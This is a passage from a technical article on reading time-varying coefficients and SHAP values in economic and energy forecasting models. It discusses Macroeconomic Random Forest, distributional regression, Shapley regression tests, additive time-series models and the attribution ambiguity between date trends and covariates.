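Here $X_t$ contains the equation's few inputs, $S_t$ is a long list of observed economic conditions, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the forest. In the US application, $S_t$ draws on 248 quarterly series and also includes a time trend, past values of the series being forecast, and summaries of each series over the previous eight quarters.

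In an MRF tree, each leaf (a final group of dates) contains a linear regression instead of an average. To split a group of dates, the program tries many conditions $j$ and cut-offs $c$, fits one regression on each side and keeps the split with the smallest total:

$$\min_{j,\,c}\left[\min_{\beta_1}\sum_{t:\,S_{j,t}\le c}(y_t-X_t\beta_1)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_1-b\rVert^2\;+\;\min_{\beta_2}\sum_{t:\,S_{j,t}>c}(y_t-X_t\beta_2)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta_2-b\rVert^2\right]$$

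The penalty $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients in each leaf towards $b$, the constant coefficients from an ordinary regression. The program then keeps splitting the new groups in the same way. At each split it considers only a random third of the conditions, so that the trees differ.

Suppose one tree splits on private employment, and its regression gives an input a weight of −0.4 in a quarter with weak employment. A second tree splits on bond yields and gives the same input a weight of −0.3 in that quarter. If the forest had only these two trees, the input's coefficient for that quarter would be the average of the two weights, −0.35. A tree can also split on the time trend, which puts a break at a particular date, so the forest can combine lasting changes in the coefficient with changes that recur in every recession.

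The method smooths the coefficients only lightly over time, so a coefficient can still change a great deal within a year. Each leaf regression also uses the quarters just before and after those in the leaf, with smaller weights. For example, if adjacent quarters get a weight of 0.5, a leaf that contains the second and third quarters of 2001 also uses the first and fourth quarters of that year with a weight of 0.5, and the last quarter of 2000 and the first quarter of 2002 with a weight of 0.25.

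The uncertainty bands come from a block bootstrap. Each tree uses a random 75 per cent of the data, drawn in two-year blocks because neighbouring quarters are too alike to count as independent. Goulet Coulombe treats each tree's coefficient as one draw from the range of plausible values and plots bands that contain 68 and 90 per cent of the draws. For a date in the training period, the bands use only trees that left out the surrounding quarters. With 300 trees, that leaves at most about 75 draws. All the bands are pointwise, meaning they apply to each date separately.

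The estimate for 1990 leaves out the nearest quarters but uses data from 2000, so it does not show what a forecaster could have known in 1990. These estimates are therefore neither filtered nor smoothed in the usual sense.

### The US unemployment figure

The equation for unemployment one quarter ahead is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = m_t + p_t\,y_t + q_t\,y_{t-1} + c_t A_t + d_t B_t$$

where $y$ is the quarterly change in the logarithm of the unemployment rate and $m_t$ is the intercept. $A_t$ and $B_t$ are factors, weighted combinations of the 248 series. The first mostly follows current activity. The second is a forward-looking factor that reflects building permits, interest-rate spreads and similar indicators. The figure has four panels, each with the two bands, the constant estimate plus or minus one standard error, and shading for recessions. A dotted line marks the end of the training data in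 the second quarter of 2007.

The intercept switches between at least two levels. In simplified form, it is 0.021 when private employment is weak and −0.018 otherwise. Because the equation forecasts a change in logarithms, an intercept of 0.021 means unemployment rises by about 2.1 per cent of its own level when the other terms are zero, for example from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent. Without a unit on the panel, a reader might mistake this for a rise of 2.1 percentage points.

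The second panel shows persistence, the sum of $p_t$ and $q_t$. It is almost flat and slightly below the constant estimate. A change in unemployment therefore carries over into the next quarter to about the same extent in recessions and expansions. The penalty favours flat paths, but it is weak enough to let the intercept move a lot, so it is probably not the main reason persistence is so flat.

The coefficient on current activity almost doubles around recessions, but it mostly stays within the band around the constant estimate. In the fourth panel, the coefficient on the forward-looking factor nearly doubles before every recession and clearly departs from the constant estimate. Without the bands, the two results would look the same. An ordinary regression averages over calm periods and the periods before recessions, so it responds too much to leading indicators in calm periods and too little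 before a downturn.

The doubling appears as a plunge because the coefficient is negative. A factor's sign is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both the factor and its coefficient leaves the forecast unchanged, so the plot needs a caption explaining what a high value of the factor means. Goulet Coulombe notes that the coefficients are easier to interpret because the factors are uncorrelated, which holds over the full sample. Within a leaf made up mostly of recession quarters, however, both factors may fall together, and errors in the two coefficients could then offset each other.

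The weight of the forward-looking factor rises again in 2008, to the right of the dotted line. The forest was trained only on data from before the crisis, and it applied a rule learned from earlier recessions to the new values of the indicators.

### Forecast gains and simulations

The forecasting test covered 2003 to 2014, with horizons of one to eight quarters. For unemployment, the version of MRF with two factors had a root mean squared error 25 to 30 per cent below that of an autoregression. One quarter ahead, it predicted the steep rise of 2008, whereas the autoregression's forecasts rose only after unemployment had begun to climb.

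Changing coefficients account for only part of this gain. Adding the eight-quarter summaries to a plain random forest reduced its error by about 15 per cent, and MRF's linear equation and other changes reduced it by another 10 to 15 per cent. The test period contains only one recession, so the evidence that the forward-looking factor becomes more important before downturns comes from one episode outside the training data and several within it.

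For GDP one quarter ahead, the error was just under 20 per cent lower than the autoregression's. For quarterly inflation, a plain forest with the summaries did slightly better than MRF. The coefficient plot suggests this was because the persistence of inflation had fallen close to zero by the test period, so a linear equation in past inflation had little to add.

Goulet Coulombe also ran simulations in which the true coefficients were known. The first set compared forecasts on series of 150 or 300 observations:

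| How the simulated series behaved | Result for MRF |
|---|---|
| Switched between regimes, then became a simple autoregression | Best at all horizons with 150 observations |
| Switched between persistent regimes throughout | Practically as good as a model designed for such switching |
| Constant coefficients | Slightly worse than an ordinary autoregression |

The second set gave the forest more than 100 candidate conditions, half of them irrelevant. MRF followed coefficients that switched, drifted or broke at one date. In one design, the coefficients were constant and only the size of the noise changed. Sims thought that a model would find false drift in this situation. MRF's forecasts in that design were only slightly worse than those of ordinary regression. The plots of the estimated coefficients show one simulated series per design, so they illustrate what the method can recover but do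 not measure how often its bands contain the true values.

MRF's performance depends heavily on the choice of linear equation. When Goulet Coulombe replaced the equation's correct inputs with random noise, MRF did no better than a plain forest.

### Comparison with random-walk paths

Goulet Coulombe estimated the same unemployment equation with random-walk coefficients and used cross-validation to choose how much they could move. The paths were nearly flat and stayed within the range of the constant estimates. Someone who saw only these paths would conclude that the relation was stable. A random walk can follow a slow drift, but to reproduce a coefficient that doubles for a few quarters and then returns to normal, it would need enough freedom to follow the noise as well. With the smoothing penalty reduced to a thousandth of its chosen value, the random-walk paths sometimes moved with the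 MRF paths but were much more erratic.

The two methods also differ in how much later data change their estimates. Goulet Coulombe estimated each model with data up to mid-2007 and again with data up to 2014. The two MRF paths stayed close together until the end of the shorter sample. The random-walk paths differed for long stretches, often most at the end, which is the part a forecaster uses. A random walk gives the most weight to observations close in time, and at the end of the sample only those from the past are available. MRF can instead use earlier periods with similar conditions.

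The choice of method changes the conclusion about the Phillips curve. With random-walk coefficients, the curve's slope declines slowly from the 1980s and reaches zero in the 2010s, as if the relationship had gradually disappeared. The MRF slope also declines, but it falls close to zero after every recession and recovers as the economy heats up. The MRF slope has a correlation of 0.81 with industrial capacity utilization.

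Goulet Coulombe then ended the training data at 1995 and used the forest to project the Phillips-curve coefficient from observed conditions. The projected values for 2000 and 2008 were as high as those of the 1970s, well above the later estimates. The timing of the rises and falls was right, but their size had changed. A coefficient can move plausibly after the training data ends and still be wrong if the rule that generates it is outdated.

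### Explaining a path with a surrogate tree

An MRF path shows when a coefficient changed but not which conditions changed it, because each value is an average over hundreds of trees. Goulet Coulombe therefore fits one small tree to the path, choosing its splits from the variables that rank highest on measures of importance. One such measure is how much the coefficient's path changes when a variable's values are shuffled.

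The surrogate tree for the unemployment intercept splits first on private employment. A second split, on a measure of debt outside the financial sector, adds an intermediate state near zero. The tree for the forward-looking factor uses private employment and the yield on medium-grade corporate bonds. In the surrogate for a monthly inflation equation, inflation appears to respond to economic activity mainly when the housing market is booming.

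Goulet Coulombe warns that a small change in the coefficient's path can change which variables the tree selects. The data contain more than 20 labour-market indicators, and several of them could replace private employment. The tree for the forward-looking factor also reacts too late, because private employment usually starts to fall when a recession begins, whereas the coefficient often moves earlier. The tree therefore describes the broad pattern but misses the early movement that makes the coefficient useful for forecasting.

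### Later tests

*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) covers a second severe downturn, the pandemic, and forecasts UK indicators from 112 monthly series. For hours worked one month ahead in 2020, the four versions of MRF were the only models that beat an autoregression. Their mean squared errors were 0.69 to 0.78 times the autoregression's, while those of the other nonlinear models were 1.05 to 1.5 times. The gain, which comes from only nine months of data, is about 12 to 17 per cent in root mean squared error, the measure used for US unemployment.

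MRF had an advantage over an ordinary random forest because hours worked fell further than ever before. An ordinary forest averages past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a value outside their range, but MRF's linear equation can. *Deep-π* (2026) cites later evidence that ordinary random forests forecast US inflation poorly in 2020–2022, though that evidence does not concern MRF.

In the coefficient panels for UK employment, persistence is much higher in some periods, including recessions, and the forest projected another increase in 2020. The flat persistence found for US unemployment up to 2007 is therefore not a general property of labour markets or of the method.

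In *Nowcasting World Trade with Machine Learning*, Chinn, Meunier and Stumpner (2023) estimated current trade volumes before the official figures appeared. MRF and a form of boosting based on linear regressions outperformed ordinary tree methods and traditional models. They chose the variables in a separate step before fitting the model, which partly addresses MRF's dependence on its linear equation.

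Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, calls having to fix the linear equation in advance a "specification gamble". The paper's method builds a forecast in small steps, adding either a tree or a linear term at each step, whichever predicts held-out data better. For US unemployment one quarter ahead, its error in 2007–2019 was 33 per cent below an autoregression's. The method splits each forecast into a linear part and a tree part but doesn't produce a path for each coefficient, so a forecaster can get large gains in accuracy but has no coefficient plot to read. After the pandemic, the linear part made several forecasts worse because some indicators signalled a recession that never came.

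### Panels for a whole forecast distribution

All these coefficients describe a single forecast value. Some models instead forecast a probability distribution, and each of its parameters can have its own equation. The location parameter sets its centre, and the scale parameter sets its width. Shape parameters determine how lopsided the distribution is and how often extreme values occur.

Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel (2024), in *Online Distributional Regression*, forecast German electricity prices for each hour of the next day in this way. For parameter $k$, the equation is

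$$g_k(\theta_k) = \beta_{k,0} + \sum_j \beta_{k,j}\,x_j + \sum_j b_{k,j}(x_j)$$

The first sum contains ordinary linear terms, such as earlier prices, and the second contains curves. The function $g_k$ keeps the parameter within its permitted range and affects the units of the panel. If $g_k$ is a logarithm, for example, a coefficient of 0.1 for the scale parameter means that each one-unit increase in the input multiplies the width by about 1.11. The model starts from data up to June 2019 and updates its coefficients every day until the end of 2020, without revisiting old observations.

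One of the curves is for residual load, the demand left for conventional power stations after subtracting renewable generation. Hirsch and colleagues plot its effect as a coloured surface for each parameter, because a single line over time cannot represent a curve. Residual load is on the horizontal axis, the date of the update is on the vertical axis, and colour shows the size of the effect. A white line traces the actual residual load. Colours far from that line show what the model would have forecast under other conditions.

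The location panel shows that a higher residual load always raises the price, most steeply at the two ends of the range. The curve in the scale panel is U-shaped, so prices are most volatile when residual load is very low or very high. When residual load is low, wind and solar are supplying a lot of power, and their output is uncertain. When it is very high, most power stations are already running, and a small change in supply or demand can move the price a lot.

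A linear coefficient would miss the U shape. If the scale is €12 per megawatt-hour at low residual load, €6 at medium load and €12 at high load, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of zero. A plot of that slope over time would suggest that residual load has no effect on volatility.

Errors in the location equation also affect the scale panel, because the model estimates the standard deviation from the squared distances between prices and their forecast centre. Suppose the true centre is €50, the true standard deviation is €5 and the model puts the centre at €46. The average squared distance is then 25 + 16 = 41, so the estimated standard deviation rises to €6.40. An analyst who sees estimated volatility increase should first check whether the location forecasts have become biased.

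The scale panel does not always show the full spread either. For a Student-t distribution, the standard deviation is the scale times $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu-2)}$, and a smaller $\nu$ makes extreme values more likely. If the scale stays at €8 and $\nu$ falls from 10 to 3, the standard deviation rises from about €8.9 to €13.9 while the scale panel stays flat.

Shape parameters are harder to estimate because they depend on rare events. Hirsch and colleagues scored the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution, with lower scores being better. In the Student-t model with a penalty on large coefficients, letting the scale vary as well as the location improved the score from 2.986 to 2.892. Letting $\nu$ vary too left it almost unchanged, at 2.893. With a more flexible four-parameter distribution and no penalty, the forecasts became unstable, with an average error above €10,000 per megawatt-hour. A shape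 panel therefore needs a band even more than the other panels do, and movement in it is weak evidence unless letting the parameter vary also improves the forecasts.

The daily estimates use no later data, so they are comparable to filtered ones. How quickly they can change depends on how fast the model discounts old observations. The main version did not discount them, so each new day counted for less as the sample grew, and the surface became slower to change. Discounting to an effective sample of one year improved the full Student-t model's score from 2.893 to 2.821, so the relations had probably changed more than the main version could show.

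## Using SHAP values and coefficient plots together

In a linear equation with time-varying coefficients, a simple product links the two displays. The forecast for date $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = a_t + \sum_i b_{i,t}\,x_{i,t}$$

On any single date the coefficients are fixed numbers, so the closed form for linear models applies. The interventional SHAP value of input $i$ is that date's coefficient times the input's distance from its reference value $r_i$:

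$$\phi_{i,t} = b_{i,t}\,(x_{i,t} - r_i)$$

A SHAP plot shows the product, and a coefficient plot shows one of its two factors.

### Why a SHAP value changes

Suppose an input's SHAP value rises from 0.5 to 2.0 between two dates. This can happen in several ways:

| | Coefficient | Distance from reference | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After, if the relation strengthened | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
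| After, if the input moved further out | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| After, if both doubled | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The SHAP plot looks the same in all three cases, so readers need the coefficient path to tell them apart. A reader who has the input's values can divide the SHAP value by the distance, but this only reconstructs the coefficient, and it fails when the distance is zero.

An input at its reference value has a SHAP value of zero, whatever its coefficient. In the heat-pump example, the temperature coefficient drifts from −20 to −35 MW per degree over a decade. If the reference is 10 °C, temperature has a SHAP value of zero on a 10 °C day at both ends of the decade. But the temperature term in the forecast, ten degrees times the coefficient, falls from −200 to −350 MW. This 150 MW drop is included in the reference forecast, along with any change in the intercept. SHAP plots seldom show the reference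 forecast over time, so readers can miss the drop.

The two displays also differ in their uncertainty. If the reference value is fixed, the standard error of a SHAP value is the coefficient's standard error times the size of the predictor's distance from that value. The Kalman filter example had a coefficient of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.14. At a distance of 4, the SHAP value is 2.4 with a standard error of 0.56. At a distance of zero, the SHAP value and its standard error are both zero, but the coefficient's standard error is still 0.14.

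Importance rankings also combine the size of a coefficient with how far the input is from its reference. If gas prices are on average twice as far from their reference as in the year before, their average absolute SHAP value doubles even if the coefficient stays the same.

### When the coefficient depends on an input

In Macroeconomic Random Forest, the coefficients depend on observed economic conditions, which are also inputs to the model. In the simplest model of this kind, the forecast is $s \times x$, where $s$ is both an input and the coefficient on $x$. Let $s = 3$ and $x = 2$, with reference values of 1 for both.

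| Inputs that keep their actual values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $x$ | 2 |
| $s$ | 3 |
| Both | 6 |

Adding $x$ raises the forecast by 1 if it comes first and by 3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 2. For $s$ the increases are 2 and 4, so its SHAP value is 3. The two values add up to 5, the total rise in the forecast from 1 to 6.

If the analyst instead holds the coefficient at 3, the model is an ordinary linear equation, and $x$ gets a score of 3 × (2 − 1) = 3. The reference forecast is then 3 rather than 1. Both scores for $x$ are correct. The score of 2 is $x$'s share of the change in the forecast when both $x$ and the coefficient move from their reference values to today's values, while the score of 3 is the change when only $x$ moves and the coefficient stays at today's value.

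In general, SHAP on the whole model gives

$$\phi_x = \frac{s + r_s}{2}\,(x - r_x) \qquad\qquad \phi_s = \frac{x + r_x}{2}\,(s - r_s)$$

The SHAP value of $x$ is the distance of $x$ from its reference value, multiplied by the average of today's coefficient and the reference coefficient. If today's coefficient is 3 and the reference coefficient is 1, dividing the SHAP value by the distance gives 2, while a coefficient plot for the same date shows 3. This mismatch comes from the averaging and is not a programming error.

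SHAP values and coefficient plots are also harder to compare when a variable both enters the equation and helps set its own coefficient, as past unemployment can in the forest's unemployment equation. Suppose the forecast is $x \times x$, where one $x$ is the coefficient and the other is the input. If $x$ is 3 and its reference value is 1, the forecast rises from 1 to 9, so the SHAP value is 8. With the coefficient held at 3, the contribution is 3 × 2 = 6, and the other 2 comes from the change in the coefficient. The plotted coefficient of 3 also understates the model's response to a small change in $x$, which is 6 per unit.

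### Testing SHAP values against outcomes

Neither SHAP values nor coefficient plots show whether an input's contributions matched what later happened. In *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2023) propose a workflow that includes a test of this. The analyst compares the accuracy of several models, computes SHAP values for the promising ones, then regresses the actual outcomes on those values. A Bank of England working paper (2022) gives the full results for their example, which forecasts the 12-month change in the US unemployment rate a year ahead.

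The models use ten inputs: the latest 12-month change in unemployment and nine hand-picked indicators, such as industrial production, consumption and the S&P 500 share index. Over 359 monthly forecasts from 1990 to 2019, the average absolute error was 0.559 percentage points for gradient boosting, 0.608 for a one-lag autoregression and 0.639 for a linear ridge regression. Most of gradient boosting's advantage came after the financial crisis began in September 2008, when the errors were 0.718, 0.811 and 0.886 respectively. In the 1990s they were 0.460, 0.472 and 0.497, in the same order.

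The evidence against the autoregression is weaker than these averages suggest. A test of the difference between the autoregression and boosting gave a p-value of 0.063. That test treats forecast errors in successive months as unrelated, although neighbouring forecasts cover almost the same year. When Buckmann and Joseph allowed for a 12-month horizon, they found no significant difference between the random forest and the autoregression.

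For the importance step, they divide each input's absolute SHAP value by the month's total and average these shares over all months. The final step is the Shapley regression:

$$y_t = c + \sum_k \beta_k\,\phi_{k,t} + \epsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the actual outcome and $\phi_{k,t}$ the SHAP value of input $k$. If $\beta_k$ is 1, the input's contributions had the right size on average. A value above 1 means that the model understated the input's effect, and a value between 0 and 1 means that it overstated it. The test asks whether $\beta_k$ is above zero, since a negative value means that the contributions pointed the wrong way.

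A linear model shows why this works. Suppose its temperature coefficient is −20 MW per degree, but load falls by 35 MW per degree during the test period. Every SHAP value for temperature is then too small in magnitude by a factor of 35/20 = 1.75, so the Shapley regression gives temperature a $\beta$ of 1.75.

| Input | Share, boosting (%) | $\beta$, boosting | Share, ridge (%) | $\beta$, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
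| Industrial production | 21.7 | 1.13 | 18.5 | 2.28 |
| S&P 500 | 19.1 | 0.94 | 31.7 | 0.91 |
| Consumption | 17.7 | 1.10 | 17.3 | 0.97 |
| Past unemployment change | 17.5 | 1.44 | 3.1 | 9.79 |
| Business loans | 6.6 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 5.62 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 6.2 | 4.27 | 4.2 | −6.82 |

All six inputs pass the test for boosting, and all but the Treasury bill rate pass for ridge regression. Personal income, oil prices, consumer prices and the money supply fail for both. The three largest contributions in the boosting model were about the right size. The contributions of business loans had the right sign but were only about a third as large as they should have been. A low importance share can therefore mean that the model has learned too little from an input.

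The p-values, like the accuracy tests, require caution because successive 12-month changes overlap by eleven months, so the 359 observations contain much less independent information than 359 non-overlapping changes would. Each $\beta$ is also a single average over thirty years, so it could be near 1 even if contributions were too large before 2008 and too small afterwards. An analyst could check for this by letting $\beta_k$ vary over time, which would turn the Shapley regression into a time-varying coefficient model with SHAP values as its inputs.

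To make their published summary look like a familiar regression table, Buckmann and Joseph report each share with a plus or minus sign taken from a linear regression. This format hides the hump-shaped effect of past unemployment, which gets +0.175 even though a moderate rise in unemployment raises the forecast more than a very large one.

Random variation in training affects results for single dates more than averages. Across ten runs with different random seeds, a neural network's forecasts for the same month differed by 0.27 percentage points on average, which is large compared with an error of 0.589. For boosting, the importance shares and the shapes of the curves hardly changed between runs, but the SHAP values for individual months sometimes differed substantially. Averaging several models reduces this variation.

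### A changing coefficient or a fixed curve

The same study shows how a coefficient can appear to change when the relation may not have. Buckmann and Joseph trained models on data up to three different dates and plotted the SHAP values of past unemployment against its observed values. The ridge regression line was flat in the two earlier models and sloped upwards only once the data included the financial crisis, so a plot of the coefficient over time would have shown a new relation emerging after 2008. The boosting curve had the same hump in all three models, though the hump became taller after the crisis.

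The slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the data lie. If the true relation is $y = x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting slope is 0. If $x$ later ranges from 0 to 2, the slope becomes 2, although the relation is the same. In the crisis, unemployment was at least one percentage point higher than a year earlier for 23 months in a row, so the data covered a part of the curve that had rarely been observed before.

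The boosting model had also learned part of the difference between recessions and normal times without a recession marker. When Buckmann and Joseph added one, they found that a large past rise in unemployment lowered the forecast further during recessions. The marker made that pattern easier to read but reduced the error only from 0.559 to 0.554. All four machine learning methods produced similar curves, so the shapes are unlikely to be an artifact of one algorithm. However, all four learned from the same few recessions, so the shapes could still reflect a coincidence in the data.

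The agreement disappeared when the models received 97 variables instead of ten. The ten most important variables then accounted for only 32 to 41 per cent of the variation in the forecasts, and different methods learned different curves for the same variable.

In *A Meditation on An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow* (2022), Goulet Coulombe raises a more basic objection. Buckmann and Joseph also tried compressing the 97 variables into a few principal components, which are weighted averages of the variables. An ordinary linear regression on three components had an error of 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of boosting on the ten chosen inputs. The components are hard to name, and the boosting model has no coefficients, so the analyst has to choose between incomplete explanations from two models with about the same accuracy. Goulet Coulombe concludes that when models are this close, the interpretation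 is a choice. This is a serious problem for a central bank that wants to explain why unemployment will rise, because the forecasts give it little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

### From SHAP patterns to a readable equation

SHAP values can also help an analyst write a simpler model, as Naviglio and Lillo (2026) did for ten US shares in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*. Their neural network forecasts the next trade's price change and signed volume from the last 20 price changes and signed volumes. Signed volume is positive if a buyer started the trade and negative if a seller did. The benchmark is a linear model with the same inputs.

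A linear model's SHAP plots are straight lines, so a bend in the network's plot shows a nonlinear effect that the linear model lacks. The network relied mostly on the latest trade. A purchase raised the forecast price and a sale lowered it, but larger trades had little extra effect. If the latest trade had left the price unchanged, the network forecast more movement in the trade's direction, but if the price had already moved, it forecast a weaker movement or a reversal.

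Naviglio and Lillo turned these patterns into an equation for the next price change $r_t$:

$$\hat{r}_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \text{sign}(v_{t-1})\,\big[C - B\tanh(\lambda\,|r_{t-1}|)\big]$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the last signed volume, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The term in brackets is a coefficient that depends on an input. With invented values of $C = 1$ and $B = 2$, the direction of the last trade has a coefficient of 1 if the price did not move, and the coefficient falls towards −1 as the last price change gets larger. The equation has six parameters, compared with about 8,900 in the network, and a second equation of the same form forecasts volume.

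The table gives the percentage of variance that each model explained in the test data, averaged over the ten shares.

| Forecast | Linear, 20 lags | Network, 20 lags | Equation, 1 lag | Equation, 20 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price change | 5.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Signed volume | 6.2 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

On average, the equation beat the linear model by more than the network did. For price changes, the one-lag equation beat the network on seven of the ten shares. On the other three, its advantage over the linear model was 62 per cent of the network's for Intel, 70 per cent for Apple and 83 per cent for Tesla.

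A simple equation with two inputs can beat a network with 40 inputs only if the network was far from the best possible. The researchers used the same network design for every share, and for some shares it forecast worse than the linear model. A better-tuned network might beat the equation. The equation's accuracy on new data is still useful evidence for the patterns, because it doesn't depend on SHAP being right. The data cover only June 2024 and exclude the most extreme observations, so they provide little evidence about how prices respond to trades in a crisis.

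Naviglio and Lillo found similar patterns when they averaged the raw data without a model, but SHAP also let them separate the effect of the last trade's volume from that of the last price change. They left out an asymmetry between price rises and falls in some shares to keep the equation short.

### Models built to be readable

An analyst can fit a readable model, such as an additive model with one curve per input, instead of explaining an opaque one. In an additive model, an input's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at today's value minus the curve's average height over the background data, so computing it requires no coalitions. Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) argue in *Infusing economically motivated structure into machine learning methods* that SHAP values alone do not make a complex model readable, because describing a model with many interactions takes a large set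 of SHAP values. They cite a user study in which practitioners often misread SHAP output and used additive models more accurately.

However, a purely additive model cannot represent interactions. It could not learn the $s \times x$ example, or that a warm evening matters less on a holiday. One compromise is to group related inputs into blocks, such as prices or financial indicators, and allow interactions only within a block. Buckmann and Potjagailo note that additive models often perform worse than random forests and boosting on standard machine learning tasks, but they consider the question open for economic forecasting. Economic series are short, and a restricted model is less able to fit coincidences.

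Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, adapt the additive approach to data with a time order. Their Generalized Additive Time Series Model (GATSM) learns one curve $g_m$ for each input $m$ and uses it at every time step. An attention module then decides how much weight $\alpha_{t,u}$ the prediction at time $t$ gives to the earlier time $u$. In a version with a single set of weights, the contribution of input $m$ at time $u$ is

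$$\alpha_{t,u}\;g_m(x_{m,u})$$

This is again a weight times a function of the input's value, and the model's plots can show the two factors separately. But the weights depend on the inputs, so changing one input can change the weights on all the others. Like the score of 3 for $x$ in the $s \times x$ example, the plotted contributions hold the weights at their actual values, so they don't show what would happen if an input changed.

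Kim and colleagues compared GATSM with 15 other models on eight datasets. They scored the models by the share of variance explained (R²), the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5) or the share of correct classifications. Higher is better for all three.

| Dataset and score | GATSM | Transformer | Best of the 15 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (R²) | 0.493 | 0.263 | 0.482, linear |
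| Rainfall (R²) | 0.073 | 0.098 | 0.098, Transformer |
| Air quality (R²) | 0.583 | 0.711 | 0.711, Transformer |
| Heartbeat (AUROC) | 0.843 | 0.690 | 0.724, additive |
| Mortality (AUROC) | 0.853 | 0.844 | 0.854, additive |
| Sepsis (AUROC) | 0.797 | 0.789 | 0.816, XGBoost |
| LSST, astronomy (accuracy) | 0.570 | 0.679 | 0.679, Transformer |
| NATOPS, gestures (accuracy) | 0.956 | 0.967 | 0.967, Transformer |

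GATSM had the best average rank, but it lost 13 percentage points of explained variance on air quality and 11 points of accuracy on LSST, probably because those data contain interactions that its curves cannot represent. It won on small datasets, where complex models overfit, and its lead over the plain linear model on Energy is far smaller than the variation between runs. These tasks are regression and classification, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasting. GATSM can also be slow. On the sepsis data, it processed 3,800 samples a second, compared with 134,600 for the Transformer.

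Su (2025) also reports that neural additive models can be much less accurate than deep networks on time series. Su's readable network, FocusLearn, uses a recurrent network to learn dependence over time, and it matched or beat deep networks. How much accuracy a readable model loses therefore depends on the design and the data, and an analyst can measure the loss by testing a readable model alongside an opaque one.

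An interpretable model can still learn something wrong, but the error is easier to see. GATSM's air-quality curves implied that very high levels of sulphur dioxide and ozone go with fewer airborne particles, contrary to what is known about pollution. The plots also marked where training data were scarce, which included these parts of the curves.

### Reading the two displays side by side

The following procedure assumes a linear equation whose coefficients vary over time.

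1. Check that both displays describe the same model. If the SHAP values come from a neural network and the coefficients from a separate regression, the product formula does not apply, and a difference between the plots may only reflect a difference between the models.

2. Draw four panels on the same date axis: the coefficient with its uncertainty band, the input's distance from its reference value, the SHAP value and the reference forecast. Keep the reference value fixed throughout.

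3. Multiply the coefficient by the distance on a few dates and compare the result with the SHAP value. If they differ, look for a different reference value, shifted date labels or a coefficient that depends on an input. In the last case, state whether the SHAP values hold the coefficient fixed.

4. If the SHAP value is near zero, look at the distance before concluding that the input has no effect. The input may simply be close to its reference value.

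5. Divide any change in the SHAP value between its two factors:

$$\Delta\phi = \bar{d}\,\Delta b + \bar{b}\,\Delta d$$

   where $d$ is the distance, $\Delta$ marks a change between two dates, and a bar marks the average of the two dates. Suppose temperature contributes 100 MW on a 5 °C day in 2015, when its coefficient is −20, and 280 MW on a 2 °C day in 2025, when its coefficient is −35. With a reference of 10 °C, the stronger response accounts for −6.5 × −15 = 97.5 MW of the increase, and the colder day for −27.5 × −3 = 82.5 MW.

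6. If the coefficient has moved by more than its uncertainty allows, check whether the input's range has moved as well. Fit a curve to each period and compare the curves at temperatures that occurred in both. If they coincide, the coefficient probably changed because the weather did. If a drop from 5 to 4 °C adds more load in the later period, consumers' response to cold has probably changed.

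## Dates, trends and causes: what the explanations cannot settle

Many forecasting models take time as an input, either as a running count of the periods or as the year, month and hour. In a growing series, the running count is correlated with every other input that grows. Past data may then not be enough to tell whether the growth comes from the date or from another input, although each input still gets a definite SHAP value or coefficient.

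### Two models with the same forecasts

Suppose a covariate $x$, such as the number of customers in thousands, grows by 2 every period, so that $x = 2t$ for periods 1 to 100. Model A forecasts demand as $0.6t$ and model B as $0.3x$. Their forecasts are identical in all 100 periods, so no test on these data can distinguish them.

With all 100 periods as background data, the average date is 50.5 and the average of $x$ is 101. At $t = 100$, interventional SHAP attributes 0.6 × 49.5 = 29.7 to the date in model A and 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 to the covariate in model B. The last column of the table shows what happens if $x$ stops growing at 200.

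| Model | Forecast, period 100 | Date's SHAP value | Covariate's SHAP value | Forecast, period 110, with $x$ still at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $0.6t$ | 60 | 29.7 | 0 | 66 |
| B: $0.3x$ | 60 | 0 | 29.7 | 60 |
| Mixture: $0.3t + 0.15x$ | 60 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 63 |

Each row describes its own model correctly, but none is evidence about why demand grew. Conditional SHAP gives 14.85 to each input in all three models because either input determines the other, so it doesn't show the difference in the last column. A regression on both inputs doesn't show why demand grew either, because all coefficients $a$ on the date and $b$ on the covariate that satisfy $a + 2b = 0.6$ fit equally well.

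An analyst can tell which kind of model is in use by running it for period 110 with $x$ held at 200. To tell which model is right, the analyst needs data from periods when $x$ departed from its trend, such as a year when customer numbers stalled. Repeating patterns cause a similar ambiguity. For example, one network forecast low Sunday load from past load, while another used the holiday marker.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this problem in *The Attribution Impossibility*. When equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be at once faithful (it matches the model), stable (it stays the same after retraining) and complete (it orders every pair of inputs). Models A and B disagree in this way, since A ranks the date first and B ranks the covariate first. A single ranking for both must either be wrong about one of them or declare a tie.

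Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining with a different random seed can reverse their order half the time. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models. This cut reversals to below 1 per cent, and it produces a tie where the data cannot separate two inputs. A tie correctly reflects what past data can show, but the averaged scores describe a collection of models, and the operator may be running only model A.

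### The choice of background period

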